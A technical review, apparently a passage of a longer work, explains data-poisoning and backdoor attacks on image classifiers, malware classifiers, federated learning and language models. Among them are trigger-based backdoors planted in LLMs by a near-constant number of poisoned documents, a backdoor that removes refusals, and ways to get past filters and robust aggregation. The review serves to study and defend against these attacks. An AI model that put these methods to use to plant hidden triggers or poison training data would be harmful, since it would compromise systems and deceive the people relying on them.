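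They then trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network gave the target the attacker's label in 90% of runs, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and 1.25% for the feature-collision objective. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8. Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that *MetaPoison* would have needed more than 500 days.

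Each of these percentages comes from only ten targets, with several networks trained for each. The attacker also knew the type of network. In a harder test, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model of undisclosed design. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction for the target in one run out of five, and was among its top five predictions in every run.

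### Attacks on a subpopulation

Attackers may care about a kind of input rather than one item or all of them. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such subpopulation attacks between availability attacks and targeted ones. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define success by two measures. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on members of the group S:

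$$\Pr\big[f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) \neq y \mid x \in S\big] - \Pr\big[f_{\text{clean}}(x) \neq y \mid x \in S\big]$$

Collateral damage is the same difference for everything outside S. The attacker wants the difference to be large on S and small elsewhere. Both measures include inputs the attacker has never seen, so the attack has to work on S as a whole.

The basic method is to flip labels within one group of similar inputs. The attacker takes examples that resemble the training data, clusters them using a surrogate model's internal representations, picks a cluster, and contributes examples from it with the wrong label. The attacker needs neither the actual training data nor the model's weights. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a large image network adapted to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used 100 clusters and added about as many poisoned examples as the chosen cluster had members.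 In the five worst-hit clusters, the error rate rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points, while accuracy elsewhere fell by 1.3 points. In one cluster, 126 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate by 74 points. Random flips at ten times that rate did far less damage in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, though they measured the damage over all inputs.

The five worst clusters out of 100 show what attackers can achieve if they can choose the group, not what would happen to a typical one. Knowing the model also helped the attacker. When the attacker found the clusters with a different type of network, the damage dropped to about 16 points. A smaller network trained on the same images lost about half as much as the large one in its five worst clusters (32.7 points). Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more boundaries specific to particular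 groups.

Some of the targeted groups were demographic. One classifier used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An attack targeting its accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school cut that accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Small groups take the fewest mislabelled examples to attack because the attacker only has to compete with the genuine examples of that group. If a group has 250 members in a training set of 25,000, the attacker can match them one for one with 250 mislabelled examples, or 1% of the data. Small groups are not necessarily more vulnerable relative to their size. When Jagielski and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400, the damage changed little. Attacking a very small group also achieves less, since few inputs belong to it.

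Jagielski and colleagues used this reasoning to prove an impossibility result. Suppose that n training examples with two possible labels come from k separate groups, and that the learning method decides how to label each group from that group's examples alone. Then an attacker can add at most n/k poisoned examples and leave the method with less than a 50% chance of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data. This is because at least one group must have n/k members or fewer. If the attacker adds an equal number of examples with the opposite label to that group, the evidence for each label is equal, and the method cannot distinguish the genuine half from the poisoned half. When the groups differ in size and the smallest makes up a share w of the population, fewer than 2wn poisoned examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − e^(−wn/2). For 50,000 training examples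 and a smallest group of 0.1%, that is fewer than 100 poisoned examples.

The theorem covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models. It is less certain to cover neural networks, because only limited experiments support the claim that they decide group by group. Jagielski and colleagues note that their results depart from the theory, because some groups were hard to attack and no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples per member. The theorem also assumes a defence that works from the training data with no human input. An owner with carefully labelled examples from the attacked group could notice the damage, but would have to know which groups to check.

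### How the attacks fare under common test conditions

Most of these researchers tested their own attacks in set-ups they had chosen. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the original experiments for four attacks and then changed one condition at a time. Under the original conditions, feature collision succeeded in 92% of 100 trials and Zhu's attack in 88%. The 92% is well above what Shafahi and colleagues had reported for a similar test, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

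The original experiments left out two common practices: stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual way of updating an image network's weights, and data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the training images. With both in place, feature collision fell to 51% and Zhu's attack to about 19%. All four attacks also weakened when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8 out of 255. Without a strict limit, some of the supposedly clean-label images were plainly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat that a human labeller might well have rejected.

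They also object to comparing attacks by poisoning rate, because at the same rate the success of an attack can depend strongly on the size of the training set. A success rate at 1% of CIFAR-10 and another at 0.05% of ImageNet are therefore not points on one scale. (Whether adding clean data dilutes an attack is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

Their benchmark fixes the conditions for everyone. In its hardest part, the attacker may alter 1% of CIFAR-10 by at most 8 per pixel, prepares the images on a ResNet-18, and faces three types of network trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues compared their attack with the earlier ones over 100 trials:

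| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.33% |
| Zhu's attack | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Gradient matching, one network | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Gradient matching, six networks of all three types | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

The earlier attacks almost never worked here. Gradient matching did work, although less often than the 90% in Geiping and colleagues' own tests, which allowed pixel changes twice as large. The last row, for which the attacker prepared the images on all three types of network, shows that an owner gets limited protection from the attacker not knowing which type they will use. Data augmentation protects only against attackers who ignore it. In a separate test, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar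 random crops and flips while preparing the images.

Gradient matching is much less effective against many targets at once. Jagielski and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and 30 targets. On average, it changed the classification of 7.2% of the targets when the researchers picked the targets at random from one class, and 13.4% when the targets came from a single cluster.

Filters may catch some of these attacks before training. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that detected over 99% of the poisoned images from both feature collision and Zhu's attack. But Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better than guessing against their own attack.

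Comparable measurements are still scarce. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), still lists standard benchmarks among the field's needs. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compare attacks using one procedure on two datasets and three classifiers, but they include no neural networks and leave clean-label attacks to future work.

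## Backdoors planted through training data

In the attacks in the previous section, the attacker chooses in advance which item or group the model will get wrong. A backdoor lets the attacker choose later, because the trigger works on any input. A poisoned example is usually an ordinary input with the trigger added, labeled with the class the attacker wants.

### How a backdoor forms

A linear classifier with one extra feature shows why this works. Let t be 1 for an input that contains the trigger and 0 for any other, and let v be the weight on t. The score is s = w·x + vt, and a positive score means the attacker's class. The model converts the score into a probability p for that class. With the usual loss for such a model, one training step of size η on an example labelled with the attacker's class changes v by

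$$\Delta v = \eta\,(1-p)\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training on a poisoned example, which has t = 1, raises v because the model at first gives the attacker's class a low probability. Ordinary examples have t = 0, so they don't change v, whatever their labels.

Suppose a typical input from another class scores −4, which gives the attacker's class a probability of about 2%. Once the trigger's weight v passes 4, adding the trigger makes the model assign that input to the attacker's class. If the learning rate η is 0.1 and ordinary data holds the other weights in place, this takes about 50 steps on poisoned examples, whether the training set contains a thousand ordinary examples or a million. If training goes through the data ten times, five poisoned examples are enough.

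A real network has to learn a feature that detects the trigger from pixels or words. That feature uses weights that also serve other purposes, so training on ordinary examples can disturb it.

### The first experiments

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and then checks its accuracy on test data. The company controls the whole training process, but the researchers planted their backdoors mainly through the training data. In some runs they also changed training settings such as the step size, which someone who only contributes examples could not do.

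Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At least 99.9% of triggered digits received the attacker's label, and the error rate on clean digits, normally 0.5%, rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a second version, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of images, even though the network still had to recognize the digit to give the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues describe the attack as succeeding with "only" 10% of the training images poisoned, a high rate by later standards.

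The second test used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes. The attacker wanted the network to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried the trigger, a picture the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untampered network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

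According to the paper's introduction, the backdoor lowers accuracy on clean images by less than 1%, but with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. To notice the drop, a customer would need an untampered network for comparison, and a customer who could train one would have no reason to hire the company. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one sign.

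Inside the traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons do the job of t in the linear example. They also outlasted some retraining. When the researchers kept the early layers and retrained the final ones on clean Swedish signs, the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. (Amplifying those neurons by editing the weights, which is a form of model tampering, widened the gap.)

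*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few examples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attack was meant to make a face-recognition network, trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses for a chosen person. With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the data, it worked around 90% of the time, and other glasses never triggered the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for the untampered network.

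Chen and colleagues also report a 100% success rate with only five poisoned images, but that attack was much narrower. The "trigger" was a single photograph, and both the poisoned images and the test images were copies of it with slight random noise. The attack is closer to the targeted poisoning in the previous section than to a backdoor that works on any face.

### What each kind of trigger hides

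Anyone who looks through the training data can easily spot a mislabeled image with a bright sticker on it. Later variants each hide a different part of the attack.

Blended triggers hide the pattern from a person reviewing the images. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern k into a photograph x as αk + (1 − α)x. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data and a stronger one at test time. They tested this with 115 poisoned images containing random noise at α = 0.2, which is hard to see. The attack succeeded 53.74% of the time when the test images used the same strength and 97.43% of the time when they used α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 it almost never worked.

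The number of images the attacker needed depended heavily on the pattern. When Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training faces at 20% strength and used them at full strength later, 57 images with purple sunglasses were enough for a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, the same number achieved only 7.25%, and the attacker needed roughly ten times as many. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

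Physical triggers are ordinary objects, so an attacker can use one without looking suspicious or editing a digital file. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles in real sunglasses and real reading glasses. They tested each person's photographs on a network poisoned with photographs of the other four and some digitally edited faces. With the sunglasses, the backdoor worked every time for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images. For the other three, it still failed some of the time after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. The backdoor therefore worked in front of a camera, but much less reliably than in the digital tests.

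With an input-dependent trigger, the attacker applies a transformation whose changes depend on the input, so there is no fixed pattern to find. The image attack WaNet, for example, warps the picture slightly. For text, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that consist of a sentence structure, a writing style or a string calculated from the rest of the input. Input-dependent triggers hinder defences that try to reconstruct one common trigger from the finished model.

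In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the desired class, so no label is wrong. In the linear example, a typical member of that class scores +4, so the model already gives the right answer a probability of about 98% and learns almost nothing from the trigger. Raising v to 4 would take about 29,000 steps on these examples, compared with 50 on mislabelled ones. The number falls to about 580 if the attacker can find correctly labelled examples that score near 0, where the model gives both classes similar probabilities. Clean-label attacks therefore depend on choosing the right examples or the right trigger.

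### A backdoor in a malware classifier

Attackers who target malware classifiers have little choice but to use clean labels, because antivirus engines label the files that the attackers submit. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a security company may need tens or hundreds of millions of such files, too many for its analysts to vet.

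The attacker in this study submits harmless programs that carry a trigger, which is a combination of values for certain features that a classifier extracts from a file. The engines correctly label these programs harmless, so the classifier trained on them learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker then puts the same trigger into malware. Severi and colleagues take the trigger's values from harmless programs in the data, because arbitrary values might produce a file that does not run.

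Unlike in the linear example, ordinary files can have some of the same feature values as the poisoned files, so training on them works against the backdoor. Severi and colleagues reason that the poisoned files can still implant it if they are dense enough in that part of the feature space, if few ordinary files lie nearby, or if the classifier has little confidence there. They look for such places with SHAP, which divides a model's score for an input among its features. A feature with a large negative SHAP value pushes the decision towards "harmless", and one near zero has little influence either way. The attacker can choose values that are rare among ordinary files, which gives the most influence over the decision boundary, or common ones, which make the poisoned files harder to detect.

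The researchers tested classifiers for Windows programs, Android apps and PDF files, and built a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without breaking it. They report high success rates in many settings, including some where the attacker had limited access to the data or the model. They also found the attack hard to detect, because harmless software is so varied that a group of slightly odd files does not stand out.

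### How few images are enough

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) compared the lowest poisoning rates at which various image attacks succeed more than 90% of the time. The last column converts these rates to numbers of images, based on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the paper's default dataset.

| Attack | Minimum rate | Images |
|---|---|---|
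| Warped image (WaNet) | 10% | 5,000 |
| Visible patch (as in BadNets) | 7% | 3,500 |
| Blended pattern | 7% | 3,500 |
| Physical object | 0.5% | 250 |
| Clean-label (LabelConsistent) | 0.4% | 200 |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 0.05% | 25 |
| Feng and colleagues' attack | 0.01% or less | 5 |

These rates apply only to particular set-ups, not to types of trigger in general. Chen and colleagues made their blended patterns work with 115 poisoned images out of 600,000, a rate of about 0.02%. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the blended attack needed 350 times that rate and 30 times as many poisoned images.

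Feng and colleagues' own attack exploits ambiguous regions between classes, where training data is sparse and a few examples can move the boundary a long way. The attacker uses a surrogate model to design a faint pattern that pushes an image of any class into such a region. Training on a few poisoned images then assigns the region to the attacker's chosen class. In the linear example, starting the altered input at −0.5 instead of −4 reduces the number of steps needed on poisoned examples from 50 to about 9.

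In tests on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time. On transformers, a newer design, the success rate was sometimes a little below 90% when the attacker did not know the model. The pattern itself causes much of the misclassification, in the same way as an evasion attack. Besides the five images, the attacker therefore needs a surrogate model and some suitable data to design the pattern.

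The paper's own results contradict its claim that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points. About ten poisoned images seem unlikely to cause such a large drop alone, so part of it may come from another difference in training.

Feng and colleagues also offer a proof that the attack's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, k, while the loss of clean accuracy grows only with their share of the N training examples, k/N. The proof assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes that each poisoned example has a fixed effect on the decision boundary, but the paper's formula for the change in the weights divides that effect by N. If the effect does shrink with N, a larger training set needs more poison, and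 the proof does not establish whether the count or the share matters.

Some image models learn from captions instead of class labels. Contrastive learning on image–text pairs trains a model to bring the internal representations of a picture and its caption closer together and to push those of mismatched pairs apart. The model can then classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Carlini and Terzis (2021) note in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that earlier poisoning attacks usually required getting examples into a curated dataset, which is difficult in practice. They show that both targeted poisoning and backdoors work against contrastive models trained on uncurated data.

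The backdoor also forms somewhat differently when the training data has no labels. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the model has to learn the trigger and the ordinary content of the poisoned images together. It groups the poisoned images with one another by their trigger and with the target class by their ordinary content. As a result, the loss on poisoned images falls about as fast as on clean ones, so a defender cannot easily identify them by how quickly the model learns them.

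### A near-constant number in language models

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets are safer because the attacker has to supply more examples. If it needs a fixed number of examples, larger sets offer no such protection and may be easier to insert examples into. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran the largest test of this so far. They tested language models, which generate text, rather than classifiers.

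Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by 50.

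The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The main experiment increased model size and data together, so it cannot show on its own that clean data has no diluting effect. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some dilution. The fine-tuning experiments, which continue training a finished model on a smaller dataset, avoid this problem by keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples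 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with a backdoor that switched the answer from English to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, with n for the size of the dataset and m for the number of poisoned examples:

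$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

According to this formula, an attack on a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about 17% more poisoned examples than an attack on 1,000 to reach the same 80% success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so extrapolating far beyond the range they tested is unsafe.

The step size had a much larger effect. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The linear example predicts a change in that direction, since each poisoned example moves v by an amount proportional to η.

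### What later clean training does

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, although the linear example predicts that it never removes one. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, though they found no clear pattern. In one run the model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which helps the attacker because nobody is then likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

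Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned examples for Llama came at the start, the attack's success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on only 100 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly contradicted the hidden behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not choose examples so well.

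Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives the full process of turning a language model into a product. Many classifiers go into use without comparable further training, so their owners can't count on such training to make the model forget a backdoor.

### Where a fixed number fails

Studies of language models from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they disagree widely about how many are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights that operates software tools. Its 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold,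 chance differences between training runs determined whether the backdoor worked. The attacker also faced an upper limit, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour began to appear without the trigger.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that far less poisoned data can backdoor an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to adapt an existing model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples with a model of 1.5 billion weights and 15 with one of 7 billion, though the second figure comes from only three runs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise found that attack success rose as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights. If this trend continues, attackers may even need fewer poisoned examples for larger models.

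A backdoor with a complicated trigger takes more samples to plant. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the backdoor had to respond only when several separate strings appeared together. The training data included inputs with some of the strings but not all, so the model couldn't just learn that one unusual feature predicts the attacker's answer. With nine strings, some runs did not reach the required accuracy within 10,000 samples, and with ten, most did not.

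The order of the data can matter too. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning were enough to plant the backdoor, though further training on clean data gradually removed it. After 10,000 clean examples, 20 were no longer enough, and the attacker needed more poisoned examples than after 1,000 clean ones. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In Pythia's original training, by contrast, the amount of clean text before the poison made no difference.

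Many papers report only the poisoning rate, so it is hard to tell from their results whether an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples or the number of them. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), for example, attacked a model that writes code for hardware design and found a success rate of 45.5% at a 1% poisoning rate and 97.0% at 10%. Raising the rate in a given dataset also raises the number of poisoned examples, so either could explain the increase.

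### Which conclusions carry over to classifiers

The basic reason for a near-constant number also applies to classifiers. They learn by the same kind of gradient steps, and clean examples without the trigger do not directly train them to unlearn their response to it. Chen and colleagues' 57 images among 600,000 are consistent with this, as is Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that the same poisoning rate can have very different effects on training sets of different sizes. But none of the image studies described here held the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the clean data a hundredfold, so a constant count for classifiers remains an inference.

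The figure of 250 comes from one trigger, one very simple hidden behaviour and models that read most of their training text once, so it does not apply to image classifiers. Image classifiers usually go through their training set many times, which gives each poisoned example more chances to take effect. In results on images, the number of poisoned examples ranges from 5 to 5,000, depending on the trigger and the training method. Pretraining can raise or lower the number. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a face network that had already learned from clean data, a blended random pattern succeeded 99.86% of the time with 11 poisoned images, while a blended Hello Kitty picture needed 1,154 to reach 92.7%.

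For the number of poisoned examples needed to stay fixed, the trigger must also be absent from the ordinary data. If correctly labelled examples contain the trigger, the attacker has to outweigh them. In the subpopulation attacks of the previous section, for example, larger groups required more poisoned examples. A backdoor triggered by a common object, such as plain glasses, would similarly have to outweigh the correctly labelled examples of people wearing them. Adding more data therefore does little to protect against a rare trigger unless some of the new examples happen to contain it with the right label.

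## Changing the weights or structure of a model

In the two-average classifier, changing the stored average of class B from 10 to 16 moves the boundary from 5 to 8, so the classifier now assigns the item at 7 to A. To make such a change, an attacker needs access to the model, which is available to its supplier, the people who write its code, the participants in joint training, and anyone who can run a program on the machine that holds the weights.

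### Retraining a finished model

The dishonest company in Gu and colleagues' experiments controlled the whole training process. Someone who redistributes another developer's classifier usually doesn't have its training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that such a person can still plant a backdoor using only the weights. Their attack is known as TrojNN.

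The attacker first picks a neuron inside the network and creates a trigger, a small patch of pixels that strongly activates it. As in evasion, the attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels step by step until the neuron's output is high. The attacker then makes substitute training data for every class by adjusting an image until the network confidently assigns it to that class. These images need not look like real photographs. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on copies of the images without the trigger, which keep their correct labels, and copies with the trigger, which get the label the attacker wants. The copies without the trigger preserve the network's ordinary behaviour.

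Fitting the trigger to the model greatly reduces the retraining needed. In the linear example of the previous section, the trigger's feature had the value 1, and its weight v took about 50 training steps to pass 4. Suppose the trigger instead drives an existing feature to 10. Each step then changes the weight ten times as much, and each unit of weight adds ten times as much to the score. One step raises v from 0 to about 0.98, which raises the score from −4 to about 5.8, more than enough to change the classification.

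Liu and colleagues reported success rates close to 100% with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, in tasks including face and speech recognition. The attacker needs the weights of the original model and a way to get customers to download the altered copy, but no access to the customers' systems. Checking the original publisher's digital signature would reveal that the copy had been altered, but would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had planted.

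### Backdoors in the architecture and the training code

A customer who retrains every weight from random starting values erases whatever a supplier stored in the weights. This does not help if the backdoor is in the architecture, the fixed plan of which calculations the network performs and in what order. Consider a linear classifier whose program computes

$$s = w \cdot x + 100\, d(x)$$

where d(x) is a fixed calculation that gives 1 if a checkerboard pattern appears in the corner of the image and 0 otherwise. Training sets w, but the number 100 and the calculation d are part of the program. Ordinary images have d(x) = 0, so training on them gives w no reason to compensate for the extra term. The customer can start again with different data and will still get a classifier with the backdoor.

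Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built such a path from operations common in image networks, and it survived complete retraining. This kind of backdoor is harder to aim at a particular class than one in the weights. The attacker can't know what the inner layers will represent after the customer retrains them, so a signal fed into those layers is more likely to scramble the answer than to produce a chosen one. To force a particular class, the attacker has to connect the path at the output and know which output the customer will use for which class.

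The attacker also has to get the customer to adopt the design, for instance by contributing to a software library or publishing a model file that contains both the architecture and the weights. Anyone who reads the design closely could find the extra path, but many customers load large models without reading the design.

An attacker can also tamper with the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes malicious code that adds the trigger to examples in memory during training. The effect is the same as data poisoning, but the stored training set never contains a poisoned example, so auditing the data would not reveal the attack.

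An attacker can also cause misclassification by changing the training code to manipulate choices that are supposed to be random. Many training programs use dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons for each example so that the network does not depend on any one of them. In *Dropout Attacks* (2023), Yuan, Oprea and Tan replace this random choice with a deliberate one. The code could, for example, switch off the same group of neurons for every example of class C, so that those neurons learn only from the other classes. Dropout normally stops once training ends, so the finished classifier uses all its neurons, including the group that never learned to recognise C and may push the answer towards another class.

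This attack leaves the data, labels and architecture unchanged, and the code can still switch off the expected share of neurons. A short log of which neurons were switched off would not expose the attack, because a suspicious pattern could occur by chance. At a dropout rate of 50%, untampered code switches off a given neuron for ten examples in a row about once in a thousand times. An auditor would have to compare which neurons were switched off with the classes of the examples over many training steps, or repeat the training with trusted code. The attacker must control the software that runs the training, as a cloud company or the maintainer of a widely used library would.

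### Scaled updates in federated learning

The participants in federated learning, or clients, each train on their own data and send the server an update u. In the basic version the server averages the n updates and adds the result to the shared weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Suppose there are ten clients, and one weight matters only for a backdoor, so the nine honest clients propose no change to it. The tenth client wants to raise the weight by 3. An update of 3 would raise it by only 0.3, because averaging divides the update by ten, but an update of 30 would raise it by 3 in a single round.

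*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes model replacement, in which a client scales its whole update tenfold to swap the shared model for one of its own. This works if the honest updates are small or cancel out, which is more likely towards the end of training. The paper reports that taking part in one round could be enough to install a backdoor. The attacker needs to control one client and know roughly how many others take part, but doesn't need to see anyone else's data. The server already sends every client the current weights.

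One defence is for the server to shrink any update above a certain size before averaging. Another is to replace the average with a statistic that extreme values barely affect, such as the median of the proposed changes to each weight, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, a rule from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), keeps the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. In the ten-client example, an attacker who takes part in every round gets the following results.

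| Server's rule | Attacker's update | Change per round | Rounds to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Average, updates limited to 0.5 | 30, cut to 0.5 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 0 | Never |

The median works this well here only because the nine honest clients agree exactly. Real clients have different data, so their updates vary. Suppose seven honest clients send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three malicious clients each send 0.3. The median of the ten values is 0.15, so the attackers reach 3 in 20 rounds if the pattern repeats, even though they only send a value that an honest client also sends. A plain average would have moved by only 0.09. The median protects against extreme values, but a group of attackers who stay within the normal range can shift it more than they would shift the average.

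*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits this scatter. The attackers estimate how much honest updates vary and shift every weight by an amount within that variation. The shifts add up over many weights, as small changes to many pixels do in evasion. The paper reports that an attacker who controls about a fifth of the clients could either damage accuracy or plant a backdoor despite several robust aggregation rules. An attacker who controls only one client out of thousands could not move the median in this way.

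Attackers can also build a backdoor around unusual inputs that few honest clients have in their data, as in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020). Honest updates then do little to counteract the backdoor, and the attacker can install it over many rounds with small updates.

Robust rules also have drawbacks for honest participants. If only one hospital out of ten has patients with a rare disease, its update may differ from the others for a good reason, and the median will tend to discard it. Some federated systems protect privacy by using cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, which prevents it from computing a median. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that determined attackers can get around robust aggregation by designing attacks that account for its limits, and that capping the size of updates helps somewhat but usually lowers accuracy.

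### What one flipped bit can do

An attacker who can't touch the training or the model file may still be able to change the weights while the model is running. The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. A common 16-bit format uses one sign bit s, five bits for an exponent e and ten bits for a fraction m:

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-15} \times (1+m)$$

In 16-bit floating point, the number 0.5 has an exponent field of 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the field becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which can overwhelm everything else the network computes, whatever the input. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005. Quantized models, which store weights as small integers to save memory, are less vulnerable to a single flip because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values and no flip can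 move it by more than 128 steps.

Rowhammer is the usual way to cause such flips from software. Main memory holds each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes it many times a second. Accessing one row very often can disturb its neighbours enough that some of their cells lose their charge before the next refresh. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write. Memory makers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh the rows beside them, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade these circuits. Manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak, so an attacker has to find them on each machine.

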